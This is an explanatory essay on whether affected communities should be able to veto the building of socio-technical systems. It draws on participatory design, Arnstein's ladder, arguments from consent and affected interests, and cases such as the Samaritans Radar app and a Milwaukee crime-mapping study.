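# Should affected communities be able to veto the building of a socio-technical system?

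## What does it mean to let affected people decide whether a system is built?

Participatory design is the practice of involving people in designing the technology they will use or be affected by. In computing it dates from the 1970s, and researchers now apply it to many kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this work concerns how a system should operate. A smaller literature concerns whether a system should be built at all, and whether the people it would affect should have a say in that decision, perhaps even a veto.

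Suppose the moderators of an online forum cannot keep up with reports of abuse aimed at its gay and transgender members. The company plans an automatic filter that would hide abusive posts before anyone reads them, and it invites twenty of these members to a workshop. They discuss which words the filter should catch, whether a hidden post should carry a notice, and how long an appeal may take. Then one member says she would rather have more moderators and better tools for blocking people, and asks why there has to be a filter. Nobody in the room can answer, because the company decided to have one before it sent the invitations.

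The workshop was about design, but she was asking about the decision to build, which is whether to commission or develop a system at all. That decision comes before the choices about how the system should work. She might think this filter is as good as such filters get and still not want it, while the member next to her wants a filter but dislikes the draft.

### What the forum would be building

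The core of the filter would be a classifier, a program that sorts items or people into categories, usually by giving each a score and acting on scores above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine learning course, explains this with spam. A model gives each email a score between 0 and 1, where 0.75 means a 75% likelihood of spam, and somebody has to choose the score above which email goes to the spam folder.

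That choice trades off two kinds of error. A false positive is an item or person wrongly flagged, such as a harmless post that the filter hides. A false negative is an abusive post that gets through. If the forum raises its threshold, the false positive rate (the share of innocent cases flagged) falls, but more abuse reaches its targets.

Rewriting the rules can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use among themselves with pride or affection. One system, Google's ShieldGemma, flags a post when its score passes 0.5. When the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model hid fewer harmless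 posts but was more likely to miss real abuse, and it was no better at telling the two apart. None of the nine systems reliably matched community members' judgments about which uses were reclaimed and which were derogatory.

A classifier can hide content only as part of a moderation system, which is the set of rules, people and classifiers that an online service uses to decide what to remove, hide or flag. A moderation system is one example of a socio-technical system, which is a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work and act on its output. The wider term matters here because the same classifier can be part of very different systems. If the forum used the classifier's scores only to sort reports for a human moderator, members would be judging a different proposal than if it used them to suspend accounts automatically.

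The affected community is the people who bear a system's effects, whether or not they use it or chose it. For the filter, this includes the people the abuse targets, who could gain protection but could also lose posts that the filter misreads. In political theory, the all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Those people may still disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs against their own group. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement.

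### Where someone can say no

A project can be stopped at several points, and at each later point more of it is already in place. When the problem is being framed, almost nothing is fixed except the goal and who is taking part. The forum could treat abuse as a shortage of moderators or as a fault in how strangers can reach each other. Once it treats abuse as a detection problem, a classifier looks like the natural answer. An objection at the framing stage is easy to act on, though it rests on guesses about a system that does not exist yet.

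Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied AI systems that organisations dropped, and two of their cases show that stopping early can avoid the work of building a system that is later abandoned. One team wanted to identify high-risk fishing operations but gave up while still defining the task, because it could not properly measure what it wanted to predict. The makers of an algorithm for predicting criminality had the same problem, but their project ended only after they had built it.

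The next stage is funding or procurement. By then the problem has an official description, and usually the type of solution has been chosen, since a grant or tender has to name what it pays for. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a study of how American cities involved poor residents in federal programmes, recounts a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents demanded to know why they had had no part in drawing up a grant proposal. The director replied that it was merely a request for planning money and that residents would be deeply involved once the money came. He then asked the 300 people present to raise their hands for or against a health clinic. In public services today, the buyer generally decides for itself whether to buy a system. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which compares rules for checking AI tools, records that the body deploying a tool decides whether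 to use AI, except for practices that the law bans.

The forum fixes the filter's categories during data collection. To train the filter, it must gather members' posts and have people label them, and the labels reflect a view of what abuse is. Some effects begin before release, because the members who wrote those posts are already contributing to the system. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power to the People?* that this should not count as participation, because people cannot participate without knowing it.

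During development, the task, data and budget are already settled, and the questions still open are the kind the workshop discussed. Participation tends to begin at about this stage. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of research and practice which found that most participatory efforts come late, after the core decisions about a system's architecture.

A pilot is a trial in which a system's output has real consequences for a limited time or group. Objectors can point to evidence for the first time, but by then some members have had posts hidden and the company has spent money on a working product. After full deployment, the forum may also have moved its moderators to other work, so switching off the filter no longer restores the earlier moderation.

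Most publicly known decisions to abandon an AI system come after deployment. Of the 91 abandoned systems that Chappidi and Singh found in a public incident database, 85% were abandoned after deployment, 5% at the proposal stage and 5% at the pilot. These shares surely overstate how often projects end late, since proposals rejected in internal meetings seldom make the news. Practitioners they surveyed described twelve abandoned projects, of which four ended during problem formulation, two during data collection, three at evaluation and only one in deployment. So organisations do stop projects early, but they decide this internally and largely for their own reasons. Across the twelve projects and five more that respondents thought should have ended, technical difficulties played a part in fourteen and ethical concerns in three.

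The last decision is whether to retire a system, and the owner usually makes that one too. Perspective, a widely used service that scores online comments for abuse, will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand, and offers websites that depend on the service no direct help in moving to another. Chappidi and Singh also found that some stopped systems returned after a pause, in another city or with one feature removed. For example, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

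### From being told to being able to refuse

People involved at any of these points can have very different amounts of power. The usual scale for this is Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. She ranked the forms of involvement she had seen by how far residents could determine the outcome. The right-hand column below applies her rungs to the invented forum.

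| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | The forum's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Members sit on an advisory board that exists to endorse the filter |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Members attend sessions on coping with abuse |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The company announces the filter and explains it |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A workshop collects opinions |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two members join the product committee, where the staff outvote them |
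| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A joint board negotiates the plan, under rules neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Members hold most of the seats, or can block the plan if talks fail |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Members run moderation themselves, with their own budget |

The important difference is between the fifth rung and the sixth. Consultation means asking people for their views while remaining free to ignore them, and placation leaves that freedom intact. A veto removes it, because a veto is the power to stop a project by refusing approval. It does not include the power to order a different project instead, so the woman at the workshop could use a veto to keep the filter out but not to get more moderators.

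Arnstein found vetoes on two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation, partnership and delegated power. In Philadelphia, which she classed as partnership, a federation of neighbourhood groups held five of eleven seats on the policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until the federation had reviewed it and negotiated any differences. Under delegated power, she described one committee of residents and another of officials, with residents able to veto if negotiation failed. She thought this suited groups too embittered by earlier "collaboration" to plan jointly with officials. But federal law gave the city council the final decision in every Model Cities programme. Richmond, California, agreed to give residents a counter-veto, but its terms were vague and untested when she wrote. A veto can also be limited from the outset by requiring stated grounds, setting a time limit,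 or allowing an appeal or override.

Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. The ladder is also incomplete as a guide to the decision to build, because it measures how much power people have but not which decisions that power covers. Forum members with a majority on the committee that sets the filter's threshold would stand on the seventh rung and still be unable to reject the filter.

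Participatory AI projects tend to sit on the lower of the ladder's middle rungs. Elmqvist and colleagues cite an application of the ladder to research on participatory AI, in which most projects informed or consulted people. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the vast majority of 80 such projects consulted communities only on narrow details. Definitions partly explain this. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of the field, counts a project as participatory AI only if it develops, deploys or maintains an AI system, which excludes a proposal that residents turned down before any work began.

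### Other ways of saying no

Refusal, a broader term than veto, means declining to take part in, be subject to or build a system, with or without a formal right to stop it. Several kinds of refusal look like a community veto but work differently.

An individual opt-out protects one person and leaves the system running. This is enough when the system affects each person separately, as with personalised advertising. It works poorly for the forum's filter, because a member who turns off the filter for her own reading cannot stop it from hiding her posts from everyone else.

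Developers can also refuse to build a system. Graeff (2020), in *The Responsibility to Not Design and the Need for Citizen Professionalism*, reports that in autumn 2019 student teams at Olin College of Engineering in Massachusetts decided not to build systems that outside partners had requested, because the systems might do harm. AAC&U's *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal* describes another refusal at the college, involving a tool meant to search the web for victims of human trafficking. A student on that team recalled, "No one had ever told me that saying 'no' was a valid conclusion." Such refusals rest on the builders' own judgement about other people's interests and can go against what a community partner asked for. They also don't bind anyone else, so the partner may look for another team.

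A regulator acts for the public at large and rules on a whole category of systems, so its ban applies throughout its territory, even to communities that want the system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits systems that pose what it classes as unacceptable risk. An affected group's veto applies to one project, and a neighboring group may approve the same system.

### How the question came up in computing

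The Scandinavian projects of the 1970s were mostly about the terms on which computers would be introduced. Researchers and trade unions worked together because they feared that automation would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. Elmqvist and colleagues report that workers gained influence over how employers implemented the technology, which reduced resistance to change. Birhane and colleagues describe how one strand of this work spread knowledge about new machines and strengthened the unions' bargaining position, while a British school treated the technology, the workers and their surroundings as one socio-technical system to manage collectively. A union that can bargain has more power than one that is only consulted, but a right to shape the technology still falls short of a right to refuse it. Large American companies then adopted participatory design in the 1970s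 and 1980s with the narrower aim of making better products in less time and for less money.

*When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (Baumer and Silberman, 2011) asks researchers in human–computer interaction to consider "whether the system should be built at all", rather than which features to leave out. It offers three tests: whether a low-tech or no-tech approach would do as well, whether the technology might cause more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves a version of the problem that suits a computer instead of the problem itself. Baumer and Silberman doubted, for example, that gardeners need temperature sensors to decide where to plant tomatoes when they could ask a neighbour. They also discussed a study of a note-taking device for church services, in which participants worried that using it would disturb the "inner stillness" of worship, and argued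 that such hesitation is a research finding in its own right. But designers are meant to apply the tests themselves, and the paper treats the churchgoers' worries as evidence without giving them any power over the outcome. The paper is not hostile to technology, and its closing advice includes continuing to build.

By 2020, critical work on algorithmic fairness was often raising the question, and on 29 January that year the FAT* conference (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) in Barcelona held a 90-minute plenary session on it. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) write in *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* that they organised the session because of the push for moratoria on facial recognition, protests by technology workers, and harm to marginalised groups from automated systems. They ran it as a "fishbowl", in which anyone in the audience could take an empty chair among the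 speakers, and one of the speakers then had to leave. The FAT* programme included two people from Jigsaw who had worked on Perspective. De'Aira Bryant, a doctoral student in robotics, spoke about face and emotion recognition in schools under the title "When Not to Deploy (Yet)", which is an objection to the timing of deployment rather than to building the systems.

The organisers saw that the central question was who decides. They wrote that an engineer or student who thinks a project unacceptable typically gets no say because the decision comes from above, and they asked what specific mechanisms would make such decisions take account of everyone affected. Shin (2020), an attendee, lists several answers in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*: more agency and ethics training for technology workers, released models that are harder to copy, rules like those for weapons, and legal enforcement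 by governments. These answers give the power to refuse to engineers or the state, not to everyone affected. Jat Singh of Cambridge, one of the speakers, later wrote the study of abandoned systems with Chappidi. Most of the practitioners who answered their survey reported no set process for deciding whether to build.

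## Why ask people whether to build, and not only how?

The company in the forum example could fairly ask why it owes its members more than a workshop on design, since it is paying for the filter and anyone who dislikes the result can leave. The five main answers appeal to consent, affected interests, freedom from arbitrary power, knowledge and bargaining. They support giving people different amounts of power. A good reason to hear people before deciding to build may not justify letting them stop the project.

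### Consent

The first argument extends a rule from medicine. A doctor may not give a patient a risky treatment without permission, even if it would probably help. The first premise is that, likewise, nobody may impose a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it. The second is that some socio-technical systems impose such risks. For example, a filter can hide a post asking for help, and a test can mark a truthful asylum claim as suspicious. If both premises are true, the people at risk may refuse, and the builder must respect their refusal.

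Medical ethics has paid more attention to permission than to refusal. In *Informed Refusal*, Benjamin (2016) observes that the phrase "informed consent" ties giving people information to getting their permission, so a request can sound like advice to say yes. She describes a grandmother at an American sickle cell clinic who said no at appointment after appointment when staff asked to enter her granddaughter in studies. Her refusal was enough to keep the girl out, because a study can go ahead without one child.

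Individual permission works less well when research affects a whole group. In 2010 *Nature* published genetic data from four Khoisan people in southern Africa and from Archbishop Desmond Tutu. The researchers had each participant's consent, a permit from Namibia's health ministry and approval from university ethics boards, but they had not asked the councils that represent the San. Benjamin reports that San leaders objected to this and to the article's label "hunter-gatherers", which carries a stigma. At a workshop in 2013, council members asked whether researchers would have to publish the share of San people who had HIV. Such a finding would affect people who had never given a sample, and four participants could not consent on their behalf.

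*Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (Zong, 2024) gives a more everyday example. A website's consent process covers only the person who uploads a photograph, but the photograph may show several people, and the uploader may not be one of them. If a company then trains facial recognition software on millions of photographs, police may use it on people who appear in none of them.

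A right to refuse also means little if refusing is dangerous. In 2009 the UK Border Agency began a pilot that tested saliva, hair and nails from asylum applicants, mainly to check whether people who said they were from Somalia were actually from Kenya. An official letter described the samples as voluntary, but the protocol let caseworkers count a refusal against an applicant's credibility. They also needed other compelling evidence, and could not make the refusal their main reason for rejecting a claim. Benjamin concludes that institutions have to make refusal a real option, because people in such a weak position take a great risk if they refuse on their own. She calls for ways for them to dissent on their own terms, though these might not include the power to end the programme.

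Individual consent is hard to turn into a community veto. The forum's members cannot opt out of the filter individually, so any one member's refusal would have to stop it for everyone. Suppose 5,000 members must agree, and each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of refusing. The probability that nobody refuses is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so a rule requiring everyone's consent would block almost any system.

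The group could vote instead, or let a council decide. But a member who loses a vote has not consented, so the medical analogy no longer justifies binding her to the result. A group that refuses the filter also differs from a patient who refuses treatment, because its refusal denies protection to members who wanted it. To justify a community veto, we must therefore also assume that the group has authority over the matter and that its members accept this authority. The San councils claimed such authority over research on the San. It is much less clear that the forum's gay and transgender members form such a group.

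The first premise also needs a limit. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, but few people think that pedestrians may therefore ban cars. If the premise covers only grave risks, consent supports a veto for each person whom a system can leave out. It supports giving a whole community a say, but a veto only if the community has the necessary authority.

### Affected interests

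The second argument combines the all-affected principle with the premise that the decision to build affects people's interests in ways that later design choices cannot undo. Once the forum has a filter, for example, members can argue about its threshold but have probably lost the chance to get more human moderators. It follows that the people affected should also have a say in the decision to build.

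Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) asks how a democracy should decide who belongs to its electorate. It cannot decide this by a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. Goodin argued that the usual electorates, such as the residents of a country, make sense because their members' interests are linked, so the underlying standard is whose interests are at stake. Taken strictly, this standard would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, because it is so hard to say in advance whom a decision will affect.

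Archon Fung's *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013) defends a version that is easier to apply, in which people should be able to influence the organisations that regularly or deeply affect their important interests. The influence need not be a vote. A member whose posts the forum sorts every day would therefore have a claim on the company, but someone who once read a thread there would not. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply the same democratic idea to AI in *Position*, a paper on what they call the "Right to AI". They argue that citizens must have the right to deliberate on AI systems' aims, their use of data and how people can seek redress, because these systems shape access to loans, political content and university places.

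Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will deeply affect all four, but nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on whom she marries. An orchestra's musicians also have no right to vote on whether their conductor retires, even if their jobs depend on it. Nozick thought that some decisions belong to other people by right and that some acts violate a person's rights. Once both are set aside, he thought, there may be no decisions left in which being affected could entitle anyone to a say. If he is right, the forum belongs to the company, and its members, like the suitors, have no right to a say.

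The reply that the woman decides alone because she has the most at stake does not fully answer Nozick. It would make the example fit a principle that gives people influence in proportion to their interests, but she would keep the right to decide even if one of the suitors cared about her choice more than she did.

A better reply is that building a system, unlike marrying, is often not a personal decision. A city that buys a tool for scoring welfare claims is spending public money and using public authority, which no official has a private right to do. The reply is less effective against a company. The disagreement is then about property rights, and defenders of the principle have to argue that owning a service many people depend on does not give the owner unlimited authority over it, much as owning land does not entitle anyone to build whatever they like there.

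In Nozick's example, each suitor also has a veto over his own marriage to the woman, though he cannot block her marriage to someone else. A member whose posts the filter will judge is more like a person about to be married than a disappointed suitor, because the system acts on her directly. This reply saves the principle by narrowing it to people in her position. Some political theorists defend a similar view, usually called the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a decision binds.

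Even in its broad form, the argument supports giving people a say, not a veto. The principle counts everyone with interests at stake, including members who face abuse every day and want the filter. If opponents could block the filter on their own, they would have more power than supporters with just as much to lose.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. The first premise of the third argument, taken from this tradition, is that people are unfree to the extent that somebody else can interfere at will in important parts of their lives. The second premise is that consultation leaves the builder free to do as it likes. So people whom a builder merely consults still depend on its goodwill, even if it listens carefully,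 and they need some check that the builder cannot set aside.

Suppose the company hears the members' objections and drops the filter. The members get what they wanted, but a new chief executive could revive the plan next year without asking anyone. Applicants in the British asylum pilot were in a much worse position. Benjamin reports that refugee advocates and a journalist, rather than any oversight body, brought the project under scrutiny. Geneticists then explained that DNA cannot establish nationality. The agency did not shut the project down at first, and it left open the possibility of a similar one later. Benjamin thinks the pilot would probably have continued without these outsiders.

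In *Data Refusal From Below*, Zong and Matias (2023) see the same kind of dependence in research on refusal, much of which is about what designers and policymakers can do. They warn that this focus risks entrenching ideas of change that "rely on the decisions and goodwill of elites".

The argument is a strong objection to consultation, but a veto is only one remedy. A court that can cancel a purchase would also limit the builder's discretion, as would an independent body to which the builder must justify its decision. Pettit thought the use of public power did not require everyone's consent, as long as people could contest it effectively.

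An unconditional veto would also create a new form of dependence, because a member who wants protection from abuse would have to rely on the goodwill of a veto holder who could refuse without giving a reason. The argument therefore fits a limited veto, with stated grounds and an appeal, better than an unconditional one.

### Knowledge

The fourth argument is that asking affected people leads to better decisions, and it does not depend on anyone's rights. Affected people often know things about a problem that the builder does not, and some of this knowledge bears on whether a system would solve the problem at all. It is most useful while the builder can still decide not to build, so the builder should ask them then.

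Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, studied what different people notice about a policing tool. In Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in 2019, they built a crime map like those police departments use to plan patrols. The tool took records of robbery, larceny and motor theft, spread each crime over the map as a small smooth hill, and added up the hills. Places with many crimes close together showed up as hotspots. Users could make the hills wider or narrower, which changed where the hotspots appeared.

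Sixty people tried the tool: 39 community members, 14 people with technical backgrounds and seven police officers. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they estimated the number of hotspots on three maps and chose where to send five patrols. The researchers then interviewed them about police use of such tools.

Community members mainly questioned the tool's purpose. One suspected it meant "putting the police where they can make the most money", as with speed traps, which might do little to control crime. Others distrusted the data because they had seen bystanders' videos that contradicted police reports. Technical participants worried more about how much an analyst's choices could change the result. The police officers asked for practical additions such as district boundaries. None of them changed the map's settings, though the researchers urged them to.

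The study shows that people without technical training can question both a system's premise and its details. It is weaker evidence that they notice what developers miss, because it did not test the developers of a real policing tool. Earlier research had already raised one of the main worries, that sending more police to an area produces more recorded crime there, which attracts still more police. Some officers also saw problems with the data. One said that when callers report a "suspicious" person and cannot explain why, the call usually means "walking while black", and that officers still have to respond.

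Not all community members opposed the tool. Several thought it would help them choose a house or a school district, and one was willing to contribute personal data. Nearly half of the participants were between 18 and 21, so the study is limited evidence of what older residents think. Some concerns came up only as people used the maps and began to understand the data behind them. People may therefore need a prototype to judge the idea properly, which would make it hard to decide whether to build before any building starts.

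Haque and colleagues also cite workshops with social workers and with parents whom the child welfare system had investigated. Both groups had serious concerns about models that predict which children are at risk, and they preferred to address the problems that had led agencies to want such models.

In one American case, this kind of knowledge changed what a team built. Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, recalls joining a project in 2016 on pretrial risk assessments, which score people awaiting trial to help judges decide whom to release. The team wanted to build a platform to check the scores for errors and bias, and invited community organisers to help design it. The organisers refused, saying that the main problem was that judges were locking up too many people before trial, and that the same court data could show this. The team dropped its plan and built a tool that estimated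 the risk that a judge would unlawfully detain someone.

The organisers had no power to stop the original project. They succeeded because their criticism convinced the researchers. The knowledge argument supports asking people early and taking their answers seriously, but it does not support a veto, because a builder can learn everything people have to tell it and still reasonably disagree. Haque and colleagues likewise recommend that community members be able to challenge a tool's purpose, which is less than a power to block it.

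### Bargaining

A builder may understand an objection and still ignore it because acting on it would cost money. The fifth argument starts from this problem. Its first premise is that a builder will accept an expensive change only if rejecting it would leave the builder worse off. Its second is that people who can only give advice cannot make the builder worse off for rejecting it. Builders are therefore more likely to act on advice from people who can stop the project, or who can leave and take something valuable with them.

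Suppose the draft filter would save the forum's company $100,000 a year but do the gay and transgender members more harm than good, a net loss they value at $30,000. They propose that a moderator check each post before the filter hides it. This would cost the company $40,000 and turn the members' loss into a gain of $20,000. The company would still be $60,000 better off than with no filter, and the two sides together would gain $80,000 instead of $70,000. But if the company is free to ignore the proposal, it will launch the draft because that saves it $40,000 more.

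Its choice changes once the members have some power:

| What members can do if the company rejects the change | Company's gain from rejecting it | Company's gain from accepting it | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complain | $100,000 | $60,000 | Reject |
| Delay the launch, which costs the company $45,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 | Accept |
| Withhold their posts as training data, so that the filter saves only half as much | $50,000 | $60,000 | Accept |
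| Veto the filter | $0 | $60,000 | Accept |

The veto improves the filter even if no one uses it. But the delay and the withheld data also improve it, because each brings the company's gain from rejecting the change below $60,000. The argument therefore supports giving members leverage, and a veto gives them the most of any option in the table.

The threat also has to be believable. These members would rather have no filter than the draft, so the company should expect them to block it. If the draft were worth even $5,000 to them, vetoing it would hurt them too, and the company might doubt that they would do it. If they withheld their posts instead, the company could train the filter without those posts, and the filter might then misread their language more often.

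A veto can also stop a project that would do more good than harm. If the members insisted on a change that cost $110,000, the company would abandon the filter, and the two sides together would lose the draft's net gain of $70,000. The company could avoid this by paying the members between $30,000 and $100,000 to accept the draft, but such payments are difficult to arrange with thousands of people.

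Barabas gives an example of leverage without a veto. She and other researchers met the Massachusetts Bail Fund to propose studies using its data. The fund's director, Atara Rich-Shea, told them that researchers often asked questions that harmed the people the fund served, and that the fund would not share data unless someone was accountable for how researchers used it. Barabas writes that this led to better research questions and to discussions about how to make the work accountable. The fund could set this condition because it had data the researchers wanted.

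Some groups try to create such leverage by pooling their data. Zong describes Salus Coop, whose members donate health data for research under a licence that sets the terms of use, and a proposal for "data coalitions" that would bargain collectively for their members. Critics reply that these schemes treat data as property or labour, and so leave people subject to the same unfair markets. Pooling data also does not help people whose cooperation the builder does not need. The asylum applicants had no data or services that the Border Agency needed, and refusing a test could count against them. A legal power to stop the project might be the only leverage available to such people, so this argument for a veto is strongest in their case.

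### What writers on refusal and participation propose

Benjamin, Barabas, Zong and Matias belong to a literature, much of it by feminist and Indigenous scholars, that treats refusal as a way to change a relationship as well as to end one. An early statement of this view, the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* by Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, combines a refusal of harmful data practices with commitments to build something different.

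Barabas writes mainly for engineers and researchers in secure positions. She wants them to turn down work that makes prisons and policing more efficient, because the people these systems target often have no chance to refuse. She also wants them to pass resources and decision-making power to community groups. She calls refusal "more than just an exit strategy" because it can reopen the question of what a project is for, as it did with the risk assessments. She does not ask for a formal veto. Her approach depends heavily on the conscience of people inside powerful institutions, though she calls their refusals only a first step.

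Zong and Matias start instead with the people who refuse. They describe any refusal by asking whether it protects individuals or a group, whether it comes before or after the harm, how far it makes change possible, and who bears the burden. These questions are meant to help people plan a refusal with whatever means they have, such as a lawsuit or a community's own rules for researchers. Zong and Matias do not propose a general veto, and much of what they describe requires no formal power.

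When people are asked matters to the decision to build, because digital data is much harder to take back than physical samples. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, gave blood samples to researchers in the hope of learning why diabetes had become so deadly among them. When they discovered that scientists had used the samples for other research, a delegation went to Arizona State University and took the blood home. Zong recounts how IBM used about a million photographs from Flickr to create a facial recognition dataset, which it released in January 2019. After a public outcry, IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but it would not tell people whether they were in the dataset and required them to identify each image themselves. People in Illinois filed a class action seeking $5,000 for each person affected. By then, other companies had obtained the pictures.

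The "Right to AI" goes further than these writers in proposing permanent institutions. Besides democratic legitimacy, Mushkani and colleagues appeal to fairness towards minorities, people's ability to form their own views, and the public's joint role in producing the data on which AI depends. They describe four levels of public power. At the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a feedback form. Companies are in charge at the second level and governments at the third, with some public input at each. At the highest, citizens hold considerable authority over AI systems. In fields such as medicine and aviation, Mushkani and colleagues would let communities set the overall aims and leave specific technical choices to specialists.

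Their practical recommendations are more modest than the highest level suggests. Cities and civic groups would set up local AI councils, which would begin as advisory bodies and might gain decision-making authority over time. The recommendations do not include a veto. The objection from arbitrary power would apply to an advisory council, because the body it advised could ignore it. Mushkani and colleagues are mostly concerned with a right to shape AI, and nearly all of their nine case studies are about people helping to build or improve something.

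PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies) is the framework that comes closest to giving communities a veto. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Envisioning Communities* for "AI for social good", such as research projects on health or conservation. They judge a project by whether it gives people, especially the most vulnerable, more freedom to live in ways they have reason to value. A large total benefit is not enough if it leaves some people worse off. Following Ismail and Kumar, they hold that communities should ultimately decide "whether and how they would like to use AI".

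Bondi and colleagues also want the partners to agree at the start that community representatives can end the project. That is very close to a veto, though the designers and other partners would have the same power. The partners would adopt this rule among themselves, so it would give no power to people the builder never invites to become partners.

The framework does not fully settle what should happen when a community disagrees. Bondi and colleagues are wary of simple majority votes, because a town might vote for a polluting factory over the objections of the people who live beside the site. They recommend discussion aimed at decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, tested structured discussion among Montréal residents who were rating and ranking pictures of streets. Discussion brought their judgments closer on some criteria but did not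 remove the disagreement. Since people can still disagree about pictures of streets, a community with the final word on a classifier will need a rule for making the decision when discussion fails.

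## When might a content classifier be wrong to build even if it is accurate?

People often object to a classifier because it makes mistakes, and its builder can respond by promising to make it more accurate. Other objections would apply even if the classifier made no mistakes. Critics raised both kinds against Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide prevention charity launched on Twitter in October 2014 and suspended nine days later.

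### How Samaritans Radar worked

Samaritans runs a telephone helpline on which volunteers listen to people in distress. According to *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, Responsible Data's case study of the project, the charity had learned of people who tweeted about suicide, got no response and then took their own lives. It wanted to give friends a second chance to see such tweets.

Anyone with a Twitter account could subscribe to Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone the subscriber followed. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists some of the phrases the app looked for, including "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to". When a tweet matched, the app emailed the subscriber a link to it and asked whether the tweet was worrying, without notifying the person who had written it. Subscribers who answered yes went to a page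 of advice on offering support.

A small number of subscribers could therefore have the app monitor many people. By 2 November, 3,000 people had activated the app and it was reportedly tracking 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). That is about 550 accounts per subscriber.

### Whom the charity asked

Samaritans had spent more than a year on the app. The Drum's *Samaritans continues to defend Radar Twitter app after backlash over safety concerns* (2014) reports the charity's statement that several groups had tested the app and contributed to it, including volunteers, social media platforms and young people with mental health problems. In PsyPost's *How suicide prevention app alerts you to signs of distress on Twitter* (2014), Jonathan Scourfield of Cardiff University, whose research supplied some of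 the key phrases, said that the early testing involved 300 young people and that the team used the results to refine the phrases and remove some false positives. Twitter's head of trust and safety outreach praised the app in Samaritans' launch press release.

So people with mental health problems took part, but the charity still failed to foresee what others like them would say. One reason may be who the testers were. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later wrote to the charity that most of them had some connection to the project and many were keen for it to succeed. The letter appears in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), a post on a blog about information law.

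The testing may also have put people in the wrong position. A tester who tries the app as a subscriber learns what it is like to receive alerts about other people, but not what it is like to be the subject of them. The only change Scourfield attributes to the testing is a better list of phrases, which is a change to the design, like those the forum's workshop discussed.

### What people with mental health problems objected to

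The first objections came from people on Twitter who had mental health problems, worked in mental health or had friends or relatives who did, as TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* recounts. They soon brought in lawyers and technologists.

Many objected that nobody had asked them. Others were afraid of who would get the alerts, since a person's Twitter followers are not necessarily friends. On the day of the launch, bearfacedlady (2014), a blogger who had been stalked through tweets in 2011, complained that the app left people no choice but to lock their accounts. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, had suggested locking accounts as a solution, and the police had given the same advice about the stalker.

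A third group, people with mental health problems, worried about losing the support networks they had built on Twitter, where they often used the phrases the app searched for. In the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), the technology writer Adrian Short argued that these users would censor themselves or leave if they knew the charity was analysing their tweets, and that some already trusted its helpline less. How We Get To Next's *Together in Public* reports that some people did lock their accounts or leave Twitter.

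The charity's main defence was that tweets are public and subscribers could have seen them anyway. Scourfield thought many people would regard the monitoring as benign. But hardly anyone will read a tweet sent at three in the morning to a few dozen followers before it disappears down the page, so it is public only in a weak sense. Responsible Data points out that an email alert makes such a tweet much more visible than its author had reason to expect.

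After the backlash, Samaritans also let individuals opt out by contacting the charity to join a "whitelist" of accounts that the app would ignore. The list was originally for organisations that often tweeted the trigger phrases. Short replied that it did nothing for people who had never heard of the app, and that people who joined would be giving the charity more information about themselves. He wrote that the app would be acceptable only if people explicitly opted in to being monitored.

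### How it ended

On 4 November the charity was still defending the app. It claimed on legal advice that it was not legally responsible for the data passing through the app, and that if it was, an exemption for people's "vital interests" would probably apply (Basu and Jones, 2015, *Samaritans Radar*). Three days later it suspended the service. Ferns cited the serious concerns of people with mental health conditions and said the charity would test changes to make the app safer. In December the regulator concluded that the app had risked causing distress and had probably broken data protection law, though the regulator knew of no complaint that anyone had been harmed.

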